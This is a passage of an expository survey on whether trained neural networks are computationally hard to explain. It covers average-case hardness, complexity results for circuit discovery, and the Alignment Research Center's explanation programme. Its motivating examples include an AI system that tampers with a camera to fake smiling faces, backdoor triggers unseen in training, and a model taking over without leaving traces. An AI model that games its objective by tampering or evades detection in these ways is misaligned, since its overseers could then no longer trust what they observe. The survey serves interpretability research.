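- From about 1 billion ($n^{3/2}$), an efficient method finds a proof.

Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient method can refute random formulas whose number of clauses is a constant multiple of $n$. Resolution, a standard way of deriving contradictions step by step, provably needs exponentially long proofs for most of these formulas. A stronger approach based on semidefinite programming also fails until the number of clauses approaches $n^{3/2}$.

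### Sparse directions and large numbers

The third candidate, sparse principal component analysis (PCA), looks more like the reader's problem. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which data vary most, and sparse PCA looks for such a direction that involves only a few of the measured quantities. For example, a layer might have a million neurons and a million recorded activations. The activations are random noise with variance 1 in every direction, except along one hidden direction that uses 32 neurons equally and has variance $1+\beta$.

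Any two of those 32 neurons have a covariance of size $\beta/32$. With $N$ activations, the error in estimating a covariance is about $1/\sqrt N$, here 0.001, so the pairs are detectable when $\beta$ is above about 0.032. A search through all sets of 32 neurons could combine the evidence from every pair and succeed for $\beta$ down to about 0.0056. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, but they match the boundaries Wein gives. Nobody knows an efficient method for values of $\beta$ in between.

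Part of the evidence that sparse PCA is hard on average is its link to planted clique. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) shows that an efficient solver for sparse PCA would also solve planted clique. It uses average-case reductions, which turn random instances of one problem into random instances of another. The paper calls such reductions "inherently delicate" because they have to produce the right distribution without destroying the hidden signal.

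Factoring is the oldest candidate. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no published method for ordinary computers efficiently recovers the primes from their product, despite decades of effort and strong incentives. Durgin and Juba (2018), in *Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs*, list factoring among the problems from which researchers derive the hardness of learning tasks. Nobody designed multiplication to be hard to reverse, but the difficulty depends on which number is being factored. About 88% of random integers have a prime factor below 100, so finding one factor is usually trivial. Cryptographers multiply two large random primes to avoid these easy cases.

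### What theorists have proved

Theorists have proved how some hardness claims depend on others, but nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which remains unproven.

In 1986 Leonid Levin identified a problem that is as hard on average as any in a large class. Each instance consists of a random program, a random input and a time limit, and the question is whether some sequence of guesses leads the program to accept the input in time. Impagliazzo and Levin later showed that if this problem is easy on average, so is every problem in NP, under every distribution that an efficient program can generate. If planted clique is hard on average, then this problem is too, even though its instances are uniformly random with nothing planted in them. The problem is artificial, however, and Durgin and Juba noted that nobody had yet shown the same for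 a natural problem with a natural distribution.

We would have stronger grounds for believing in average-case hardness if it followed from worst-case hardness. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a broad class of arguments cannot derive it from the hardness of NP-complete problems unless a widely held conjecture is false. Miklós Ajtai found a partial exception in 1996, proving that certain random lattice problems are hard on average if approximating the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is hard in the worst case. The 2026 result about networks with a frozen random first layer also assumes that lattice problems are hard.

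The failure of known methods can be misleading evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose we have a million variables and between about a million and a billion random equations, each fixing whether the sum of three variables is odd or even. Low-degree polynomials can't tell whether a solution exists, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving equations by substitution, settles it quickly. If a small share of the equations contain errors, elimination breaks down, and researchers believe the problem really is hard.

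For some years theorists conjectured that, with enough symmetry and some added noise, the failure of low-degree polynomials implies hardness. Kothari (2025) disproved one version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, and Mao (2026) disproved the standard polynomial-time version in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Both results weaken one of the main reasons for thinking planted clique is hard, though neither shows that it is easy. Durgin and Juba also mention assumptions about other random constraint problems that researchers relied on until new work disproved them in 2015.

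### How far the precedent reaches

These problems undermine the inference that hardness requires an adversary. In the unplanted cases, where nobody hid anything, chance alone seems to produce instances that no known efficient method can solve. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) lists many more such problems, including spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets.

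But theorists chose these distributions, often because independent coin tosses are easy to analyse, whereas gradient descent produces weights that depend on one another and on the data. Changing the distribution can change whether a problem is hard, as it did for dictionary learning with randomly generated sparse codes. *ETH Hardness for Densest-$k$-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015) notes that many average-case instances of worst-case-hard problems are tractable.

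The hardness also occupies a limited range of settings. For $n=1{,}000{,}000$ the rough boundaries are:

| Problem | Nothing to find or refute | Believed hard | Efficient methods work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted clique, by clique size | up to 33 | 34 to a few hundred | above about 1,000 |
| Sparse PCA, by extra variance $\beta$ | below 0.0056 | 0.0056 to 0.032 | above 0.032 |
| Refuting 3-SAT, by number of clauses | below 4.26 million | 4.26 million to 1 billion | above 1 billion |

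The hard range for planted clique widens as the graph grows, because $\sqrt n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, so a larger network could leave more room for hardness. But a reader who has the network can often move a problem out of the hard range by generating more activations, while a statistician may have only a fixed sample. In the sparse PCA example, 32 million activations instead of one million would be enough to find a direction with $\beta=0.0056$ by looking at pairs.

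Rare features, which sparse autoencoders tend to miss, would take far more data to find. A feature that takes the value 1 on one text in 10,000 adds a variance of only about 0.0001 along its direction, so the same method would need about 100 billion activations to find it. This estimate overstates the difficulty, because a rare feature produces occasional large values that other methods can use, while the hidden direction in sparse PCA only adds a little noise to every sample.

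## Has anyone shown that typical trained networks are hard to explain?

No one seems to have proved that typical trained networks are hard to explain. Theorists have proved that many precise questions about neural networks are hard in the worst case, but their proofs use hand-built networks, and training may never produce anything similar. Other researchers have begun to find explanations with formal guarantees for some trained networks.

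### Questions about a decision

People often say that simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) examined this claim in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* by asking how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. Every input and output is 0 or 1, so a loan application would be a list of yes-or-no answers. They compared multilayer networks with decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and with perceptrons. A perceptron has no hidden layer and approves an application when a weighted sum of the answers reaches a threshold.

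| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ answers reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some $k$ answers settle the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Do these particular answers settle the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

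A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The complete problems are the hardest in each class, and unless P = NP, no efficient method solves all their instances. For a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to NP problems.

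The question about particular answers resembles ruling out a disposition. A bank could fix the input "this customer has not proved their identity" and ask whether its model will refuse to share account details no matter what else the message says. One message that gets the model to share them proves that it won't always refuse, but there may be no short proof that it always will.

These results hold even for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer measure of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36. That result depends on an unproved assumption and applies only to networks whose weights have limited precision.

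### How to build a hard problem into the weights

The proof that the smallest change is hard to find starts from an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. Given a list of pairs of items, the task is to choose at most $k$ items so that every pair includes at least one of them.

Barceló and colleagues turn the list into a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (B or C) and (C or D)", and then build the formula out of neurons. A ReLU neuron can compute "not $x$" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ as well as AND, and these two operations are enough to make OR. For this kind of formula, the construction simplifies to one hidden layer with a neuron for each pair. The neuron for A and B is

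$$h_{AB} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B),$$

which is 1 if both answers are no and 0 otherwise. The output neuron approves the application only if every hidden neuron is at zero.

If an applicant answers no to all four questions, all three hidden neurons are 1 and the network rejects the application. No single change is enough to get it approved. Changing B to yes, for example, leaves the neuron for C and D at 1. Changing both B and C gets the application approved. The smallest change is therefore the smallest set of items that covers every pair, so an efficient method for finding it in every network would also solve every vertex cover problem efficiently, and with it every problem in NP.

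The theorist chooses this network's weights to encode a hard list of pairs instead of training it, and the theorem does not establish how often gradient descent would arrive at such weights. A reader could recover the whole formula from the weights, but working out what its rules imply together is hard. This would still be an obstacle in a network without superposition, where every neuron had a clear meaning.

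### Questions about circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about a network's internal parts. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. Some of their questions concern the network's behaviour on given inputs, and others its behaviour on every possible input.

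| Task | On given inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most $u$ neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any $k$ or fewer neurons from a given set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains one known breaking point | polynomial | open |
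| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | polynomial | open |

The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the search is limited to small circuits. But finding neurons that respond to a named concept, the task closest to checking for that concept, is easy. A computer only has to run the labelled examples through the network and compare each neuron's activation with a threshold.

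A circuit is called quasi-minimal if it has one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The full network gives the right output. If the network with every neuron removed does not, then removing the neurons one at a time, in any order, must break the output at some step. Binary search finds such a step in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that step form the circuit, which may still contain many that do nothing useful.

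Checking for redundancy is feasible when the set of suspected backups is small enough for a computer to try every combination.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why methods for finding circuits perform unevenly. One popular method removes each component whose removal has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is also harder than finding one that works on given inputs, which partly explains why a circuit can match a network on a test set and fail elsewhere.

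They also ruled out several kinds of approximate solution, including efficient methods that give a wrong answer in only a small number of cases. This is much weaker than average-case hardness because the limit applies to the number of errors rather than their share. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with the length of their description, so the result does not exclude a method that fails on one network in a million, which would still be an enormous number of networks.

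### Ignoring unrealistic inputs

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) found in *Hard to Explain* that these questions can become harder when unrealistic inputs do not count. They add a detector, a second model that decides which inputs are realistic, and an explanation has to hold only for the inputs it accepts. For example, certain pixels may be enough to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, even though they would not be enough if the rest of the image could show a cat.

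If the detector is a multilayer network, the questions become as hard as they are for multilayer networks, even when the classifier is simple. For example, finding the smallest change for a decision diagram goes from being solvable in polynomial time to being NP-complete.

The same happens when both the classifier and the detector are perceptrons. To reverse the decision, the weights of the changed inputs must add up to at least some total. The detector can require that they add up to no more than that total. Together, the two conditions force the sum to equal the total, and choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total is a classic NP-complete problem. Two decision diagrams do not cause this jump, because they can be combined into one larger diagram.

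These results use a distribution over inputs, but the classifier and the detector can still be any models of their type, including specially constructed ones. Amir and colleagues list this worst-case analysis among the limitations of their work, and Barceló and colleagues do the same for theirs.

### What an average-case theorem would need

A theorem about typical trained networks would first have to define a distribution over them. This means specifying the architecture, the source of the data, the random starting weights and the training procedure, and how all of these change as networks grow.

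A theorem showing that typical trained networks are hard to explain would also need a precise property to decide, such as whether 50 neurons are enough to reproduce a certain output, or whether any message makes the model leak a customer's details. Both answers would have to be reasonably common among trained networks. If 99.9% of honestly trained models never leak, a method that always answers "no leak" is right 99.9% of the time without examining the model. For a property like this, the theorem would have to show that it is hard to prove there is no leak, because guessing correctly is already easy.

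Finally, the theorem would have to show that every efficient method, known or unknown, gives the wrong answer for at least some fixed share of the networks in the distribution, however large the networks are. To answer the optimists fully, it would have to hold even when the method can use the training data and training record as well as the weights.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove that typical trained networks are hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) continues earlier work comparing types of model by complexity class. The 2026 theorem by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa comes closer, but it concerns a random first layer that training never changes.

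Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far points the other way. They cite the fact that current methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not behave like the full network. These are problems with existing methods, and a better method might not have them.

Finding circuits is probably hard on average for some distributions of networks, but these networks are built by hand from random graphs. One of the proofs by Adolfi and colleagues turns any graph into a network with a neuron for each point and each link, so that a small enough circuit exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of a certain size. If the graph is random with a planted clique, finding the circuit is at least as hard as finding the clique, which theorists believe is hard for typical graphs.

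Hardness proofs are difficult to extend to trained networks because the theorist can no longer choose the weights. The hard problem would have to enter through the training data or the starting weights and remain after gradient descent, and nobody can exactly describe the weights that gradient descent produces in a large network. A proof that did not assume some problem is hard would also have to show that P ≠ NP. There is also a conjecture that explaining a trained network is no harder than finding it, which, if true, would rule out some theorems of this kind.

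### Circuits with guarantees

A method can work on the networks people have even if the problem is hard in the worst case. For example, a computer can translate an NP-complete question about circuits into a question about whether a logical formula is satisfiable, and programs that answer such questions often work well in practice.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers, which are programs that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. They run the full network $f_G$ and a copy of the candidate circuit $f_C$ on the same input, holding everything outside the circuit at fixed values. The verifier then tries to prove that

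$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $Z$ consists of small regions around chosen inputs. Another guarantee lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that inputs from a region could give them. This deals with the problem that the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing output.

They also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with $\oplus$ gives $x_2$, because the other terms cancel.

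| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some one part breaks it | parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | part 1 |

Parts 2 and 4 together form a circuit that reproduces the network exactly, and neither part can be removed. Part 1 alone also reproduces the network exactly, so even a proof of faithfulness does not single out one explanation.

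A stronger guarantee takes more checks. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. Each check may be a long run of the verifier. Verifiers often save time by calculating loose bounds on the output, so they can fail to confirm a circuit that is faithful.

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on vision models that are standard in verification research. Their circuits came with proofs, while even infinitesimal changes could break circuits found by sampling. But the proofs cover only the regions around the chosen inputs, and these vision models are very different from a language model that reads customers' messages. A proven circuit also shows which parts are enough to produce the output, but not what they mean.

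Knowing a system's structure can sometimes make it possible to answer a question about every possible input. In the preprint *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asked which input variables a system could do without. For a system given as a compact circuit, checking whether even one variable can be dropped is coNP-complete. But one example is a decision tree that classifies digits, reading each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks are enough to determine its predictions on 510 held-out images, but it needs 15 to do so over all 4.3 billion possible combinations.

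Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs that all get the same prediction, so the audit only had to look for pairs of boxes that have different predictions but overlap on every block the classifier keeps, rather than try the 4.3 billion combinations. A neural network does not come with a list of boxes like this.

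## Is explaining a trained network harder than training it?

Nobody knows whether explaining a trained network is harder than training it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit behind some of the backdoor results, conjectures that a computer could find an explanation of a network with about as much computation as it took to train the network. If this is true, anyone with enough computation to train a network honestly also has about enough to explain it. No one has proved the conjecture or found a clear counterexample, and ARC cannot yet explain some trained networks that have only a few hundred weights.

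### Searching for an explanation during training

ARC asks less of an explanation than most interpretability researchers do, because no person has to understand it. It only has to be specific enough to distinguish between different reasons for the same behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may predict a smiling face because it expects a person to stand in front of the camera, or because it expects someone to hold up a picture of a smiling face.

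The argument starts from the hope that an explanation is no larger than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Suppose 175 billion numbers are also enough to explain one of its behaviours, and a program can check a proposed explanation with little computation. Then exhaustive search would find the explanation at least as quickly as it would find the model, because there are no more candidates to try. Real training improves a network in small steps, so the argument must also hold for each step. If we have a good explanation of the network at one step, the change needed to update it must be no larger than the change training made to the network. ARC finds it plausible that gradient descent would meet this condition, but has not proved it.

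The main objection, which ARC itself raises, is that an explanation can be longer than the model it explains. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines from a cell's neighbours whether it lives at the next step. The rule takes about 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in what happens on the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rule.

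The reply uses gliders, patterns of five live cells that move diagonally across the grid. A glider that crosses one spot will later reach another, so gliders create correlations between distant places, but these are noticeable only if the grid is big enough for gliders to arise often by chance. Suppose each cell starts alive with probability one half. A glider in one particular position, with a border of dead cells, fills a square of 25 cells, so it appears at any given place with a chance of 1 in $2^{25}$, or about 1 in 34 million. A simulation of a billion random cells would start with about 30 of them. A search through random squares would find one after about 34 million tries, which is less work than running the simulation for one step. A pattern too rare for such a search to find would usually also be too rare to affect the result.

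ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it. The glider reply covers regularities that appear when the model runs on typical inputs. A trigger that never occurs in training produces no regularity to explain. For such cases, ARC plans to explain the normal behaviour and then check whether each new instance happens for the same reason. The plan works only if a computer can tell the reasons apart, and ARC's hardest example for it comes from number theory.

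### Two reasons for passing the same test

The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a random $a$ below $n$, computes the remainder of $a^n$ on division by $n$, and passes $n$ if the remainder is $a$. A prime always passes, while most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, $2^{15}$ leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 15, so 15 is not prime.

A few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3\times 11\times 17$. A number passes for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. (ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* leaves out the condition on repeated factors. The number 9 shows why it is needed, since 2 divides 8 but $3^9$ leaves a remainder of 0, not 3.)

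| $n$ | Prime factors $p$ | $p-1$ | $n-1$ | Passes for every $a$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 | Yes, because $p-1$ and $n-1$ are the same number |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 14 | No, because 4 does not divide 14 |
| 561 | 3, 11, 17 | 2, 10, 16 | 560 | Yes, because $560 = 2\times280 = 10\times56 = 16\times35$ |

If a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the primes 3, 11 and 17 that does not divide $a$, so $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If one of these primes divides $a$, both remainders are zero. The remainders therefore agree for 3, 11 and 17, and so also for their product, 561.

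Below a billion there are about 51 million primes and only 646 Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass the Fermat test. Someone who studied random numbers that pass would almost certainly see only primes, and would conclude that the test detects primes. That conclusion fails when a computer searches for a number that passes and also has some property that primes lack. For example, no prime above 3 has digits that add up to a multiple of 3, but 561 does, and it passes the test.

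ARC worries about an AI system that searches for actions that make a camera show smiling people. In ordinary data, the camera shows smiling people because people in front of it are smiling. If tampering with the camera is easier than making people happy, the search will find tampering, just as the search above finds 561. If no efficient method can distinguish real smiles from tampering, interpretability won't either.

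The bank's model would have the same problem if an odd message falsely raised its signal that the customer had proved their identity. A reader could correctly explain how the signal works on ordinary messages and still be unable to recognise the odd one.

The Fermat test also shows that finding something can be easier than explaining it. The test does not look for factors, and a program that had learned it would not have learned to recognize 561 as composite, because 561 passes for every base coprime to it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's theorem for more than three centuries before they had efficient, reliable tests in the 1970s.

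### Why the example falls short

Good tests do exist. The Rabin–Miller test begins where the Fermat test ends and keeps halving the exponent. For $n=561$ and $a=2$, the remainders are

$$2^{560}\to 1,\qquad 2^{280}\to 1,\qquad 2^{140}\to 67 .$$

Dividing $67^2$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If $n$ is prime, the only numbers from 1 to $n-1$ whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$ are 1 and $n-1$, so 561 is not prime. We can also use 67 to factor 561, because $67-1$ shares the factor 33 with 561 and $67+1$ shares the factor 17.

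Primes and Carmichael numbers are therefore easy to tell apart, and the example is not a counterexample to the conjecture. ARC knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. It is still unclear whether a computer that had learned the Fermat test could find a better test without a mathematician's help. ARC sees no obvious way to automate this, though it thinks a short list of changes to the Fermat test, such as marking which parts to randomise, might produce a better one, in which case the extra search would be small.

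ARC guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering. The odds are low partly because the claim would cover number theory and physics as well as neural networks. The lack of counterexamples is also only weak evidence for it, because nobody has precisely defined "different mechanisms".

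### Could the search also find the plain form?

One answer to the fear of obfuscated networks is that whatever process finds an obfuscated circuit could also find its plain form. This is nearly trivial for a human obfuscator, who scrambles a readable program that anyone watching would have seen. Gradient descent doesn't start from a readable version, so the answer depends on a stronger assumption, that an observer can keep translating the network into a plain form while training changes it.

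ARC's nearest formal statement is the "train and explain" claim in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the random choice of training examples. The claim is that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that uses the same seed, takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$, and produces an explanation $E(s)$ of the weights. If $E$ takes exactly as long as $T$, training and explaining a network takes twice as much computation as training it alone.

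$E$ can follow the whole training run because it has the seed, so this claim doesn't help a customer who receives only the finished weights. Even if the claim is true and $E$ exists, someone would still have to invent it. That could take a long time, since every step of the Fermat test was known for centuries and nobody turned it into a better test.

### Outrageous coincidences

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC bases that assumption on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the cause and expect to find one.

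ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits built from gates that can each be undone. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. The coincidence $P(C)$ is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

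- for every $C$ with property $P(C)$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ gives $V(C,\pi)=1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no $\pi$ gives $V(C,\pi)=1$.

The advice serves as the explanation. For $n=10$, about a million inputs ($2^{20}$) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of their outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about $e^{-1024}$, or 1 in $10^{445}$. A circuit that flips every bit produces none, for the simple reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

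The conjecture asks $V$ to reject only 99% of random circuits. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists believe is false. The 1% allowance also lets $V$ accept circuits that have a plausible reason to satisfy the property but happen not to. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ settings of the scrambled bits then matter, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of breaking the property, so about 37% of such circuits have the property by chance. Since $V$ must accept all of those, ARC expects it to accept any circuit of this kind.

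ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. Even if true, the conjecture would establish only that short reasons exist, not how hard they are to find, and random circuits differ from trained networks.

### Random wide networks

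Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards networks. To repeat ARC's argument, they needed random networks that behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They showed that very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights do this exactly when the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and averages to zero over a bell curve:

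$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0 .$$

The function tanh meets this condition and ReLU does not, because ReLU is never negative. If two inputs have correlation $k$ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ follow bell curves with correlation $k$. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 and then to 0.68, and it approaches 1 as layers are added, so a deep random ReLU network responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU makes its average zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and 0.36, and on towards zero.

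Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each 1 or −1, and $n$ outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. This does not seem rare. Each of the $2^n$ inputs makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so we would expect one such input per network on average, and about 37% of random networks would have none. An algorithm that must accept all of those networks cannot reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would fix this, because we would then expect $2^{n/2}$ such inputs.

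Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their proof uses an approximation, and the dependence between outputs is only polynomially small, whereas it is exponentially small for random reversible circuits. The weights are untrained, so the result does not cover the structure that gradient descent produces.

### Competing with sampling

For practical work ARC needed a way to tell whether an explanation is any good. Since 2025 it has used a competition with random sampling. Anyone can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. An explanation passes if it lets a computer estimate the average by reasoning from the network's structure, with no more error for the same amount of computation. In symbols, if $G$ is the estimate and $M(x)$ the network's output on a random input $x$, the requirement is

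$$\bigl(G-\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\bigr)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The matching sampling principle is the claim that every network has a short explanation that achieves this.

ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough analysis predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and by pure chance the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation is then that the other 90 bits don't matter. It doesn't account for the 49% itself, but it lets a computer get the exact answer by running the 1,024 cases.

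An explanation could pass a test just by containing the answer. ARC's remedy is to test it on many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that it cannot list the answers in advance. A remaining weakness is that ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", its term for estimates made by reasoning from structure.

By the end of 2025, ARC had a method that matched sampling on a simple geometric problem, estimating the share of directions that lie on the positive side of several random planes. It also believed it had one for wide networks with random weights, supported by experiments and a proof sketch. It had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained. In 2026 it opened a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform. Entrants are given the weights of a randomly initialised network and must predict each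 neuron's average activation more accurately than a comparable number of runs would. ARC chose random networks because good methods for trained ones are hard to design "even for tiny models".

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has worked longest on the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

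| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 1 error in 13,000 | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

When the input is two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, the network compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which region of the plane the input falls in. In four of the six regions, knowing which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. The line $x_0=x_1$ runs through the other two, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in two thin slivers next to that line, which contain about 1 in $2\pi\times2{,}048\approx 13{,}000$ inputs. A few calculations gave this error rate, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

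ARC also counts, in bits, the checks in an explanation that could have come out otherwise. For this network they add up to about 40 bits, plausibly as many as training needed to pick out the weights. ARC regards an explanation as complete when the two amounts match. Checking region by region does not scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of reading steps.

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out 5 of the 16 neurons. They track the largest number so far, or the largest when one recent number is left out. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret this way. This partial understanding was enough for ARC to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. ARC still can't explain from the weights why the trained network gets 95.3%, and has posed this as an open challenge.

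In a comment on ARC's plans, one reader claimed to have met it, reporting an accuracy of 0.953019 calculated from the weights, identical to the sampled value. Such a match would be odd if the two estimates were independent, because a sample of a million inputs would be off by about 0.0002. Both figures may come from the same sample, in which case the method sorts the network's errors by type without predicting how many there are. The reader's code was private, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim.

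### The odds, and the objections

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he argues for this from the record of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually made sense of nearly every surprising result they could compute. The second, which he puts at "less than 50-50", is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated ones, and he hopes it can find the explanations too.

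Paul Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months. He presents the approach as a backup, and estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He is no more confident in any single alternative, and thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano has joined OpenAI's board, but he gave that interview as a private citizen.

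One reader of his announcement asked what an explanation of a chess program would be like if no human could read it. ARC replied that it would not teach anyone the rules of chess or contain statements such as "the model is not trying to win". Instead, a computer could use it to predict how likely the program is to win from a given position, and the predicted chance would drop in games where the program was not trying. So even if ARC fully succeeded, people would still be unable to read large networks, but they would get reliable answers to questions they can state exactly.

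The other objection was that the questions that matter can't be stated exactly. Whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager had misunderstood and who else was affected, and none of this is in a model's weights. On this view, even a perfect account of the computation would not settle whether the model had manipulated someone or helped them. ARC's approach does depend on an outcome to ask about, such as whether an investigator would find something badly wrong. ARC conceded that this question would miss a model that took over without leaving anything to notice, and that asking about causes beyond what people can observe would take further philosophical work.

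## Does the opacity of evolved organisms tell us anything about trained networks?

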